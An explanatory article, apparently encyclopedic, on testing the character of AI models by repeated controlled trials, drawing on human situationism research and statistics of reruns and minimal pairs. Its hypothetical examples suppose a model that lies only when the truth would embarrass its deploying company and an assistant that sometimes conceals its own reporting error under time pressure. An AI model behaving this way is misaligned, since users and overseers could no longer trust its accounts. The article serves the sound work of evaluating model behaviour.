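# Testing the character of AI models by repeated controlled trials

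## What a character trait claims and how it was tested in people

Testing an AI model's character by repeated controlled trials means running the same model many times on written scenarios, changing one detail at a time, and recording what it does. Researchers use the method to check claims such as "this model is honest" or "this model gives way under pressure". Philosophers have argued about what it takes to be honest or kind since Plato and Aristotle, and psychologists have tried to settle the matter by experiment for about a century. Much of the best-known evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers observed each participant once. Researchers can run a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through the same scenario thousands of times. This raises the question of whether claims about a model's character are more testable than claims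 about a person's.

### What a trait claim asserts

A character trait, such as honesty, is a lasting disposition to act in a characteristic way when the situation calls for it. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris (2002) asked what behaviour would justify saying that a person has a trait. He began with the condition that the person acts accordingly whenever the situation calls for it. This is too strict, since one lie in ten years does not make an honest person dishonest, so Doris instead required that the person act accordingly with a probability *p* markedly above chance.

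Doris left "markedly" vague on purpose, because the standard differs from trait to trait. Loyalty may require an almost perfect record. Compassion may require only that a person help on some of the occasions when they could, and a few failures of nerve may be enough to make someone a coward. Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, quotes Doris's example of a strict standard. Parents who hire a babysitter are predicting that he will not harm their children next Tuesday between seven and eleven, and a good average over many evenings would not reassure them.

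Two requirements sit behind the single number *p*. *Stability* means showing the same conduct on repeated occasions of the same kind of situation. *Cross-situational consistency* means showing the conduct a trait implies across different kinds of situation, including some that make it difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates the pair with temperance. A temperate woman eats moderately at restaurants, this month and next month: that is stability. She is also moderate at home, in airports, alone, among friends, and in drink and sex as well as food, and that is consistency. (Doris lists a third requirement, that a person with one good trait will tend to have others, but it does little work in his case and one can drop it without touching the first two.)

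A person's conduct can be stable without being consistent across situations. Someone might eat sensibly at every restaurant for twenty years and drink too much at every wedding. Doris calls such a narrow disposition a *local* trait, and he accepts that people have many of them. He expects local traits to be so specific that a person may always help in one situation and never in another that looks almost the same. Everyday words like "honest" and "compassionate" seem to describe *global* traits, which produce conduct that is both stable and consistent across situations. Doris disputes the claim that most people have global traits.

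Doris adds that behaviour is good evidence of a trait only in situations that make the behaviour hard, or at least do not lead everyone to behave that way. He calls these situations diagnostic. If someone chats happily at a party where everybody is chatting, an observer learns little about her, because the party is enough to explain her behaviour. Aristotle also required that a good act be done for the right reasons, but Doris starts with behaviour, arguing that a trait which no conduct could count against would be untestable.

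### The experiments behind situationism

Situationism is the view that minor features of situations explain behaviour better than broad traits do. It became a movement in psychology after 1968, when Walter Mischel argued that theories of personality assumed a consistency in behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. From the late 1990s, Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used the argument against virtue ethics, the approach that puts good character at the centre of morality. They focused on compassion because psychologists had run far more experiments on helping than on any other moral behaviour. A few of those experiments recur throughout the literature.

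The smallest intervention was a dime left in the coin-return slot of a public telephone. In 1972 the psychologists Isen and Levin arranged for some users of the telephone to find a dime, while others found nothing. Each person then had a chance to help a woman who had dropped some papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reports that 88% of those who found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of those who did not. The experiment is usually said to have involved about 41 people, so the 4% would be one person out of about 25.

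Doubts about the dime result came early. The abstract of *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), a two-page follow-up, calls it important "if replicated". Levin and Isen reported a second version of the effect in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, in which people could help by posting a letter that someone seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark repeated the letter version in *Dimes and Helping* (1976), and people who found a dime posted the letter no more often than those who didn't. That failure concerns only the letter version, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral character notes replication problems with the original dropped-papers study as well. It also notes that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. A good mood therefore probably does make people somewhat more helpful,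 but the jump from 4% to 88% is not a reliable measure of how much.

Latané and Rodin's "lady in distress" experiment, published in 1969, varied who waited with each participant. Students in a waiting room heard a woman climb onto a chair to reach some papers, fall, and moan over an injured ankle; the sounds came from a tape, as Time magazine described. Of the students who waited alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing.

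*Inhibition of helping behavior by a similar or dissimilar nonreactive fellow bystander*, a later experiment with 60 male undergraduates, found a similar rate of helping among people who were alone, 65%. Beside a passive stranger, the rate was 35% when the experimenters had presented the stranger's attitudes as unlike the participant's, and 5% when they had presented them as similar. According to *Bystander Effect*, by the psychology replication project FORRT, later research supports the general finding that company discourages helping, and also shows that the effect varies with group membership and the kind of emergency.

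Philpot and colleagues, whose work is cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral character, studied 219 recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. But on average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders at each incident intervened. A victim in a crowd could therefore expect someone to help, even though any given bystander probably would not.

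The study of hurried seminarians is the most instructive case because its published report is detailed enough to reconstruct nearly everything that was done. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) began with 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who filled in questionnaires about the kind of religious person they were. Of these, 47 came back for the experiment, which ran over three days in December 1970, and the researchers kept the data of 40. Each student read a short text and prepared a talk on it to give in the building next door. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger whom two religious men have passed by, and the rest read a passage on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant then told the student that he was already late, that they were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. In the alley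 between the buildings, a man sat slumped in a doorway. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by, and afterwards rated the student's response on a six-point scale without knowing which instructions the student had received.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those due at once and 10% of those already late. The percentages and average scores together are consistent with groups of 8, 22 and 10 students. Darley and Batson admit in a footnote that the middle group is so large because of a mistake in the random assignment. Later authors quote the contrast between 63% and 10%, which with those group sizes means five students out of eight against one out of ten.

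The subject of the talk had no statistically significant effect on whether students helped. The study's best-known irony is that several students stepped over the victim on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan. But 53% of the students with the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others, or ten of 19 and six of 21 by the same reconstruction. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect, so it is weak evidence that the parable made no difference.

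None of the questionnaire measures predicted who would help, but one was associated with how the 16 students who offered help went about it. Those who treated religion as an open search for meaning made tentative offers and listened to the man's answer, while students of firm doctrine were more likely to insist on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ. Darley and Batson inferred that the situation controls the instant decision to stop, and that personality can affect what a person does next. They formed this idea after seeing the data from only 16 people, so it is best treated as a suggestion for further work.

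Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience tested whether people would do harm on request. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The participant did not know that the shocks were fake. In experiment five, the man was screaming in agony and demanding release by 270 volts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral character, 80% of participants went at least that far, and 65% continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

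Alzola lists several small changes to the setup that greatly changed the results. When participants chose the shock level themselves, 3% gave the maximum. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, 21% obeyed to the end. When somebody else pressed the switch while the participant did a side task, 93% went along. Standard personality measures did not distinguish the most obedient participants from the most defiant.

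### What one observation per person can show

In each of these experiments, the researchers tested each participant once, in one condition. This is a sound way to learn how a situation affects a group, but it cannot show whether any member is consistent. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that person *i* helps in a given situation. Testing each person once estimates the average of the *p*ᵢ over the group. Stability and consistency are properties of the individual *p*ᵢ, and the average does not determine them.

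In the alley, 16 of the 40 students helped. Two different kinds of seminary could have produced this result. In the first, 40% of students would help on every such walk and the rest never would, so every student is perfectly stable. In the second, none are, because each student helps at random on 40% of his walks. If 40 students from either seminary walked through the alley once each, the expected number of helpers would be 16.

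The comparison between situations has the same problem. Helping fell from 63% to 10% as the hurry increased. That fall is consistent with a firm ranking of students from more to less compassionate, in which the few who stop when late are also the ones who always stop when they have time, but it is equally consistent with no ranking at all. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to send the same student through the alley many times, sometimes late and sometimes early, and he would recognize the setup by the second walk.

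Some researchers have observed the same people repeatedly, as Hartshorne and May did with schoolchildren in the 1920s, but studies on that scale are slow and expensive, which Doris says is why there are so few. Psychologists have mostly relied on questionnaires in which people describe themselves. The answers are orderly, but they often correlate weakly or not at all with what people do. Knowing someone personally doesn't provide much better evidence, since even close friends see each other on a limited number of occasions and in a limited range of settings.

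Harman and Doris have a reply that does not require observing anyone more than once. If most people were compassionate, they argue, a dime or a passive stranger could not change how a whole group behaves, because compassionate people would help either way. Suppose that a share *v* of the population has the virtue, and that a person who has it helps in the unfavourable condition with probability at least *q*. The group's rate of helping is then at least *v* × *q*, so *v* is at most that rate divided by *q*. If 10% of hurried students help, and a compassionate student would help at least four times in five even when late, at most 12.5% of the students are compassionate. In Milgram's experiment five, where 35% of participants stopped before the end, the same *q* implies that at most about 44% were compassionate.

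This is a real inference about traits from single observations. It supports roughly what Harman and Doris concluded, that most people lack the traditional virtues, but not the stronger thesis that traits do not exist. Alzola quotes Harman writing in 2000 that there is no evidence people differ in character traits. Harman later withdrew from that position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral psychology documents, and Doris never held it. Doris also allows that a few people may be thoroughly virtuous.

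The first weak point in the inference is that the rate is imprecise. One helper in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 45%, which would allow more than half the students to be compassionate. No single experiment of this size can support the conclusion. Alfano, in *A plague on both your houses*, complains that many studies from the 1970s and 1980s had very low statistical power, with as few as 20 people in a condition, and that the most troubling findings, in which something trivial steers behaviour, have replicated worst. His examples are mainly effects of priming and framing, where a passing cue or a choice of words is supposed to change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral psychology answers that the case rests on many converging findings, not on a handful of famous ones. That answer is fair for the broad claim that situations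 matter a great deal, which Alfano also accepts. He cites estimates that features of situations account for 24 to 74% of the variation in behaviour, against 3 to 18% for broad traits. But these features are things like a duty to perform or a threat of blame, which a sensible person has reason to respond to.

The second weak point is *q*, the probability that a compassionate person will stop when she is late and somebody is waiting for her. Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can temporarily leave people unable to notice and act on moral reasons, so many of these experiments do not test the trait. Darley and Batson had found something similar in their interviews. Some hurried students did not see the man as someone in need until they thought back on it, and others were anxious and torn because the experimenter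 was depending on them to arrive. If a compassionate student in that position would stop only one time in ten, the ceiling on *v* rises to 100%, and the result puts no limit on how common compassion is.

The psychologists Sabini and Silver offer a related explanation in a reply summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral character. They suggest that people hold back in the bystander experiments because they fear embarrassment. A person who consistently fears looking foolish could appear very inconsistent to an observer scoring her for compassion.

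None of this applies to the dime study, since no one would accept an empty coin slot as an excuse for failing to help. But the dime study is also the one with replication problems. At best, then, the situationist argument limits how common a virtue can be, and that limit depends on a judgment about what a good person would do in an odd situation. The argument leaves open whether any particular person has the virtue.

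### Language models and the argument to be examined

A language model is a program that continues text. Its *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that turn the text it receives into a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The *prompt* is the text that a user or tester supplies. The *context* consists of the prompt, any earlier conversation, and the words the model has produced so far. The model usually draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to a truthful answer on one run and a false one on the next. Developers first set the weights by training on a huge amount of text. They then adjust them in *post-training*, using example answers and ratings of answers, so that the model behaves like a helpful assistant. They try to give it traits such as honesty mostly at this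 stage. A *rerun* is a fresh run of the same model on a given prompt, with no memory of earlier runs.

A tester can describe the slumped man in the alley to one model a thousand times under time pressure and a thousand times without it. As long as the developer doesn't change the weights, every run starts from the same point, so the model can't learn from earlier runs what the test is about. The tester can therefore estimate *p*ᵢ for that one model, in as many situations as she wants to write, whereas the psychologists could estimate only an average over people.

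Doris's work on people supports the first two premises of the argument that models are the better subjects. The third follows from how language models work. The fourth joins the two halves of the argument and needs the most scrutiny, because it relies on an inference from the runs a tester has collected to a disposition that should also hold in situations she never wrote. In the conclusion, "more testable" means that evidence testers can practically obtain could count more strongly for or against the claim.

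1. A trait claim is a claim about an individual's conduct over many occasions and across many situations.
2. The evidence about people samples those occasions and situations thinly.
3. Testers can sample a model's conduct densely and under controlled conditions.
4. Dense, controlled sampling of conduct tests a trait claim.

Therefore, trait claims about models are more testable than trait claims about people.

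## What averaging over many occasions can establish

An early exception to testing each person once came in the 1920s, when the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 8,000 American schoolchildren several chances to cheat, lie and steal. The children had reason to think that nobody would find out. In some tests, the researchers secretly recorded the children's answers, then had them mark their own work from an answer key. The children also did puzzles with their eyes shut, on which a high score was practically impossible without peeping. Other tests let them exaggerate how many chin-ups they had done alone, or pocket coins from a puzzle box.

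### Honesty in schoolchildren and the 0.30 ceiling

Hartshorne and May measured consistency with correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that how much a child cheated on one, compared with other children, exactly predicted how she compared on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it was no guide at all. When the researchers repeated nearly the same test some months later, the correlation was high, at about 0.8 for copying from an answer key. Between different kinds of test, such as copying answers and taking coins, it averaged about 0.23. The children's conduct was fairly stable but not very consistent across situations, in the terms used for the temperate woman.

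When Walter Mischel reviewed personality research in 1968, he found that correlations between a measure of a trait, usually a questionnaire, and what people did on a particular occasion rarely passed about 0.30. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), puts the limit for correlations between behaviour in two different situations at about 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel later wrote that researchers had spent decades looking for personality in the wrong place, by expecting people to keep the same rank order on a trait across situations.

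A correlation of 0.30 is small but not negligible. Suppose half of a group helps a stranger, and researchers split the group in half by compassion score. At 0.30, about 65% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers would help. The score would account for only 9% of the variation in helping, which is the square of the correlation. Mischel's critics replied that the effects of situations are not much larger. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted several famous situationist results into correlations, including the effect of hurry on the seminarians, and got values of around 0.4.

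### Epstein's answer and the arithmetic of averaging

Seymour Epstein gave a more fundamental reply in 1979, arguing that the correlations were low because they compared one act with another, and a single act is mostly noise. Whether a student is friendly at noon on Monday depends partly on how friendly she is, but also on how she slept, whom she met and what they said to her. Over many occasions, these other influences largely cancel out. Epstein had students keep daily records and found that one day's records poorly predicted another's, while averages over about two weeks often correlated with each other at 0.8 or more.

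The gain from averaging follows from a simple model. Suppose that every observation of a person is the sum of a trait level, which stays fixed, and an error, which changes from one occasion to the next. Let *T* be the variance in trait level between people and *E* the variance of the errors. The correlation between two single observations is then

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *E*).

Averaging *k* observations leaves *T* as it was. If the errors are independent, it divides *E* by *k*. Putting *E*/*k* in place of *E*, and writing the result in terms of *r*, gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since the early twentieth century:

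*r*ₖ = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

Here *r*ₖ is the correlation between two averages, each based on *k* separate observations of the same people. If *r* is 0.15, half of Mischel's ceiling, the formula gives 3 / 3.85, or about 0.78, for 20 observations and 15 / 15.85, or about 0.95, for 100. So a measure that looks almost useless on one occasion can rank people very reliably when averaged over a hundred, although most of the improvement comes in the first 20.

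The formula assumes that every observation reflects the trait to the same degree and that the observations' errors are unrelated. Twenty chances to copy from an answer key would not meet these assumptions as a test of honesty, because some children copy out of anxiety about their marks, and a child who is anxious on the first test will probably be anxious on the twentieth. Averaging does not remove an error that all the observations share. It would give a precise figure for how much each child copies from answer keys, but that figure would still reflect anxiety as well as honesty.

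Because *r* describes differences between people, it would be close to zero if every child told the truth on 99 occasions out of 100. Yet every child would be honest by Doris's standard of acting well with a probability markedly above chance. A high *r*ₖ shows that some children are reliably more honest than others, but the most honest might still cheat half the time. Making a claim about one individual, whether a child or a language model, therefore requires knowing how often that individual acts well, as well as how they rank against others.

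### More occasions or more situations

In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake tested Epstein's answer on 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They chose to study conscientiousness, and undergraduates told them which behaviours counted as conscientious at the college. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that the researchers observed the students repeatedly over a semester in classrooms, dormitories and the library. The 19 measures included punctuality and the neatness of a student's notes.

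Averaging over occasions raised the average correlation between measurements of the same behaviour from 0.29 for single observations to 0.65. It raised the average correlation between different behaviours only from 0.08 to 0.13. A student who was punctual in one half of the record was usually punctual in the other half, but her punctuality was a poor predictor of the state of her notes.

Averaging raised one figure much more than the other because it removes only one of the three sources of variation in each measure. The first source is general conscientiousness, which affects all 19 behaviours. The second is the student's lasting habit in one kind of situation, such as always arriving on time for lectures. The third is chance differences from day to day, which averaging over more occasions of the same behaviour removes. In the single-observation figures, general conscientiousness accounts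 for about 8% of the variation, particular habits for another 21%, and chance for the remaining 71%. Even with unlimited occasions, therefore, the correlation between two behaviours would level off at about 0.08 / 0.29, or 0.28. The averaged figures suggest an even lower limit of 0.13 / 0.65, or 0.20.

More data can refute a trait claim in this way. A psychologist who had seen each student only once in each setting could have blamed the correlation of 0.08 on noise and still believed in a strong general trait. Averaging removed much of the noise and the correlation hardly moved, so noise no longer explains it. Similarly, suppose a language model admits its mistakes in 98% of runs on one scenario and 30% on another. With five runs of each, the gap could be put down to chance. A thousand runs of each would show that the gap is real and that the claim that the model admits its mistakes in both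 kinds of situation is false. Running the first scenario another ten thousand times would not change that.

Dense, controlled sampling of one situation tests only part of a trait claim, namely whether the model's behavior is stable in that situation. Testing whether the behavior is consistent across situations requires sampling many different ones, and rerunning the same situation more times is no substitute.

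Epstein and other defenders of traits responded to the Carleton figures by proposing to average across situations as well. If the 19 measures correlate at 0.13 on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a combined score a reliability of 19 × 0.13 / (1 + 18 × 0.13), or about 0.74. On this calculation, the students did differ in how conscientious they were overall, and a total over all 19 behaviours would have measured the difference fairly well. Mischel and Shoda accept that a total over enough situations will be reliable as long as the average correlation across situations is above zero.

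But a total score can be reliable even when a student's conduct is very uneven. Two students with the same score could differ on most of the 19 behaviours. One might be punctual with chaotic notes, and the other late with tidy notes. The 0.74 supports the claim that one student is more conscientious than another on the whole. It gives much less support to the everyday claim that a student is conscientious, meaning that she can be relied on in lectures, at her desk and in her room. Much of the argument between the two camps came from confusing these claims.

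### Traits as distributions of behaviour

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, proposed a definition of a trait that fits both sets of findings: the whole distribution of a person's momentary behaviour. On this view, an extravert spends time at every level of extraversion, including the lowest, but her distribution is centred higher than an introvert's.

Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) tested this in three studies. Students went about their ordinary lives for two to three weeks and reported several times a day on how they had just been behaving. In this kind of study, participants use each report to rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each participant ends up with dozens of scores per trait, enough to plot a distribution.

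The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. According to Fleeson, one person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other, and it varied as much as their emotions did. Yet when he split each person's reports into separate periods, the averages for those periods correlated at around 0.9. Someone who was more talkative than most in the first week was also more talkative than most in the second, though she might be silent at any given hour. How much each person varied was also stable.

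More recent data are similar, with a slightly larger share of the variation due to differences between people. In the daily-life part of *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), these differences accounted for 48% to 58% of the variation in momentary behaviour, depending on the trait, and the rest was variation within each person.

In the 2001 study, people described their own behaviour, so they might have imagined the swings. The stability might also have come from their timetables rather than from them, since most people have the same classes, friends and job from week to week. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, addressed both doubts by bringing 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions. The researchers controlled the situations, and 183 observers rated the participants' behaviour. Features of each person's distribution,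 such as its average, still correlated at about 0.80, and most of the variation was still within people.

Of the human studies described here, this one comes closest to what a tester can do with a model. The same people took part in many sessions, the experimenter set the situations, and others rated the behaviour. Collecting 20 sessions per person took nearly 2,000 hours of session time. Unlike a rerun model, the participants also remembered their earlier sessions. The study concerned broad personality traits such as extraversion. An account that expects everyone to act at every level of a trait fits moral traits less well, because a theft counts against someone's honesty in a way that a quiet evening does not count against her extraversion. A person who regularly acted dishonestly would not be honest merely because her average was high.

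*How Stable, Really?* describes later work by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher that compared ordinary personality questionnaires with repeated reports of behaviour. The questionnaire scores generally predicted people's overall levels of the matching behaviour. This weakens the complaint that questionnaires correlate poorly with what people do, because that complaint rests largely on comparisons with single acts. But here too, people reported their own behaviour.

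### Stable patterns of exceptions

Fleeson's distributions show how much a person's behaviour varies but not what it varies with. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied the second question at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers followed the children over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child, and recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression and compliance, along with the event that provoked it.

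The researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They used these conditions to classify situations, rather than place, because a dining hall can contain a fight or a friendly chat. The conditions most often concerned whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with another child or an adult. From these two features the researchers chose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer approaching in a friendly way, an adult giving praise, an adult giving a warning, and an adult punishing the child by taking him out of the group's activity.

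Most children are more aggressive when someone teases them than when someone praises them, so the raw scores would mainly have shown how the situations affect everyone. The researchers therefore scored each child against the average for each situation. A child's profile showed in which situations he was more or less aggressive than the others. They built two profiles for each child from separate sets of encounters and correlated them. If a child's behaviour were only a general level of aggression plus noise, the variation in his profile would be random and the two profiles would be uncorrelated on average.

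They were related, with average correlations that Mischel and Shoda give as 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when a peer made a friendly approach. An average over all five situations would show only that each child was somewhat aggressive, or not very. It would leave out the situations in which each child was aggressive, which anyone running the camp would most want to know.

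Mischel and Shoda call these patterns "if ... then" profiles, such as "if an adult warns this child, then he lashes out." The correlations were moderate, and weak for friendly talk. When the researchers looked only at the three unpleasant situations, the profiles for verbal aggression and compliance held up, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.45, but those for whining and friendly talk were no longer distinguishable from chance. Even so, some of what Epstein's method averages away as error is a lasting feature of the person.

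The Carleton data support this too. Students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than students who did not. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, the profiles of the self-described consistent students correlated at nearly 0.5 over time, while the others' profiles were barely stable. The students who called themselves consistent may have been right, if they had noticed that they behaved the same way each time a familiar situation recurred.

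A more recent study, *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations* (Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues, 2021), used written scenarios, which makes it a closer match for tests of language models. Participants filled in a trait questionnaire and later said how they would respond to two scenarios, presented on separate occasions. Two further studies used reports from daily life, for a total of 671 participants. The researchers removed whatever the questionnaire score could predict, then checked whether the remainder matched between the two situations. It did, and the match was closer when the situations were more alike. Their example is a man whom colleagues see only at conference dinners, where he is always first on the dance floor. His colleagues could not learn from watching him at more of these dinners whether he is an extravert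 or just dances at conference dinners.

However, a profile is only as good as the tester's list of situations. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers divide situations by features that mean nothing to the person, the person's behavior across them will look random even when it is highly predictable. The camp researchers could ask the children's companions which features mattered, but someone testing a model has to guess, or vary features one at a time to see which change its behavior.

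### What an average leaves out

Even a perfectly measured average predicts a person's next act only weakly. Under the model behind the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between a person's true long-run average and one further observation is the square root of *r*. With *r* = 0.15, that is about 0.39, which is within the 0.3 to 0.4 range that situationists had quoted as the limit on what traits can predict. The same value of *r* can therefore produce both Epstein's high correlations between averages and Mischel's low correlations with single acts.

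Measured correlations for single reports are often lower, because a questionnaire does not perfectly measure a person's average. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives 0.21 as the typical correlation between a person's extraversion score and one report of how extraverted she was at that moment. A correlation that low is little help to the parents in Doris's example, who need to know how a babysitter will behave next Tuesday.

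An average also doesn't show where the exceptions fall. Two models could each answer truthfully in 95% of runs, with the runs divided evenly among 20 scenarios. One lies at random, in about one run in 20 on every scenario. The other is truthful in every run on 19 scenarios and lies in every run on the twentieth, where the truth would embarrass the company that deployed it. More runs would only bring their measured averages closer together, but scoring each scenario separately would be enough to tell the models apart with ten runs per scenario.

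## Rerunning a model with one thing changed

To find out whether hurry made one particular seminarian walk past the man in the doorway, a psychologist needs to know what the seminarian did when he was late and what he would have done at the same moment with time to spare. She can observe only one of these. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In notation close to his, *Y*₁(*u*) is the response of a person or object *u* under a treatment, and *Y*₀(*u*) is the response of the same *u* without it. The effect of the treatment on *u* is *Y*₁(*u*) − *Y*₀(*u*), but no experiment can observe both responses.

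### Both halves of a minimal pair

Researchers who study people usually settle for the average effect, which they estimate by randomly assigning some people to be late and others to be early. Holland points out that if the effect varies widely between people, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to any one of them.

Physical scientists often get further by relying on what they know about the object. Someone who flicks a light switch on and then off believes she has seen how the same room responds to both. She is assuming that the response doesn't depend on when she flicks the switch, which Holland calls temporal stability, and that the first flick doesn't affect the response to the second, which he calls causal transience. She could also compare two rooms, assuming they are so alike that either can stand in for the other (unit homogeneity). People satisfy none of these assumptions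 well. A student who has walked through the alley once will remember the man, and no two students are similar enough to stand in for each other.

A language model is much more like the light switch, because each rerun starts afresh. It also doesn't get tired. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists the capacity for repetitive work without loss of focus among AI's strengths. A tester can therefore give a model both halves of a minimal pair, in any order and as often as she likes. She can also measure how much of its behavior is due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) observes that nobody can measure this directly in people, because they can't forget what they thought the last time they were asked.

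Holland's problem survives at the level of the single run. The model draws its words at random, so if it lies in one run, the tester cannot see what that same run would have produced from the other prompt. What she can estimate for both prompts is the probability behind the draws. Let *p*(*x*) be the elicitation probability of an act given prompt *x*, meaning the probability that a single run on *x* produces the act. If *x*′ is the other half of the minimal pair, the effect of the changed detail on this model is

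*p*(*x*′) − *p*(*x*).

Suppose the prompt casts the model as an accounts assistant that has just found a mistake in a figure it supplied earlier. In *x*, the board will read the report in ten weeks, and in *x*′, in ten minutes. The act is telling the user about the mistake. John Stuart Mill described this kind of comparison in 1843 as the method of difference. If two cases share every circumstance but one and the outcome differs, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. Holland adds that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so this pair measures the effect of ten minutes against ten weeks. To measure the effect of having a deadline at all, a tester would need another prompt that mentions none.

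Shapiro, Meincke and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool for this routine in *The AI Behavioral Observatory (AIBO)*. The researcher writes a control prompt and a treatment prompt, specifies how to score each reply, and chooses the number of runs. Their first study used about 28,000 conversations with a single model to test whether classic persuasion techniques work on it. A follow-up used 126,000 conversations across several models.

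### How many runs a difference needs

The share of runs that produce the act estimates *p*(*x*). The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value through chance alone. For the difference between two prompts with *n* runs each, it is

√[ *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))/*n* + *p*(*x*′)(1 − *p*(*x*′))/*n* ].

Suppose the accounts assistant reports its mistake in 90% of runs with ten weeks to go and in 85% with ten minutes to go. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.00009 + 0.0001275), or about 1.5 percentage points. The five-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

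An experiment with 20 people in each group would have a standard error of about 10 points. If the researchers found the same gap, the interval would run from about −15 to 25, and they could not tell whether the deadline had made people less honest, more honest or neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, they would need about 680 observations of each version, far more than the 40 in total that Darley and Batson had.

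Sometimes a tester needs no reruns. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the software that runs the model can often report the probability of each possible word, so she can read off, for example, that "yes" has a probability of 0.87. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends doing this wherever possible because it eliminates the noise between runs. It doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, since the answer then depends on a long chain of randomly drawn words. Testers also have to rerun models that act over many steps, such as by sending emails or editing files, and models from some companies that don't disclose the probabilities.

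Miller advises against lowering a model's *temperature* to reduce the variation between runs, because doing so changes what the tester is measuring. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so nearly all the variation disappears. On a yes-or-no question, a model that tells the truth with probability 0.51 and one that does so with probability 0.99 would both tell the truth every time at temperature zero. A tester should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

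### Rewordings and different situations

If two prompts differ only in the deadline, running each one a thousand times can show that they produce a behavior with different probabilities. To tell whether the deadline is the reason, we also need to know how much the probability changes when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

A model's conduct can vary between reruns of the same prompt, because its output is sampled at random. It can also vary between paraphrases of one situation, and between different situations, such as a wrong figure in a report and a missed delivery to a customer. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, takes two terms that psychologists use for similar distinctions in people and applies them to models. *Test-retest reliability* is whether the same test gives the same score on another occasion, and *parallel-forms reliability* is whether equivalent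 versions of a test give consistent scores.

Good test-retest reliability does not guarantee that a model's answers will stay the same when the prompt changes slightly. Lin describes how one group of researchers reported human-like moral preferences in GPT models, and another group reversed many of them by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Running the original prompts a million times would have made the estimates very precise, but it would not have revealed that many of the preferences depended on the labels.

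To separate the effect of rerunning a question from the effect of rewording it, a tester has to vary each while holding the other fixed. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) first asked each question ten times in the same words, with a different random seed each time, and calculated the standard deviation of the answers. It then set the temperature to zero, asked the question in 30 different wordings, and calculated the standard deviation again. If a model gave fewer than two valid answers to the repeated question, for instance because it refused, the paper left the first standard deviation undefined, since recording zero would have counted a refusal as perfect stability.

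In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that changes which preserve a question's meaning accounted for up to half of the variation in whether a model answered standard test questions correctly. They treat this estimate as an upper limit because they ran each wording only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Typing errors and odd spacing consistently lowered scores. Paraphrases made little difference to most models, but they lowered GPT-5's score by between five and six points.

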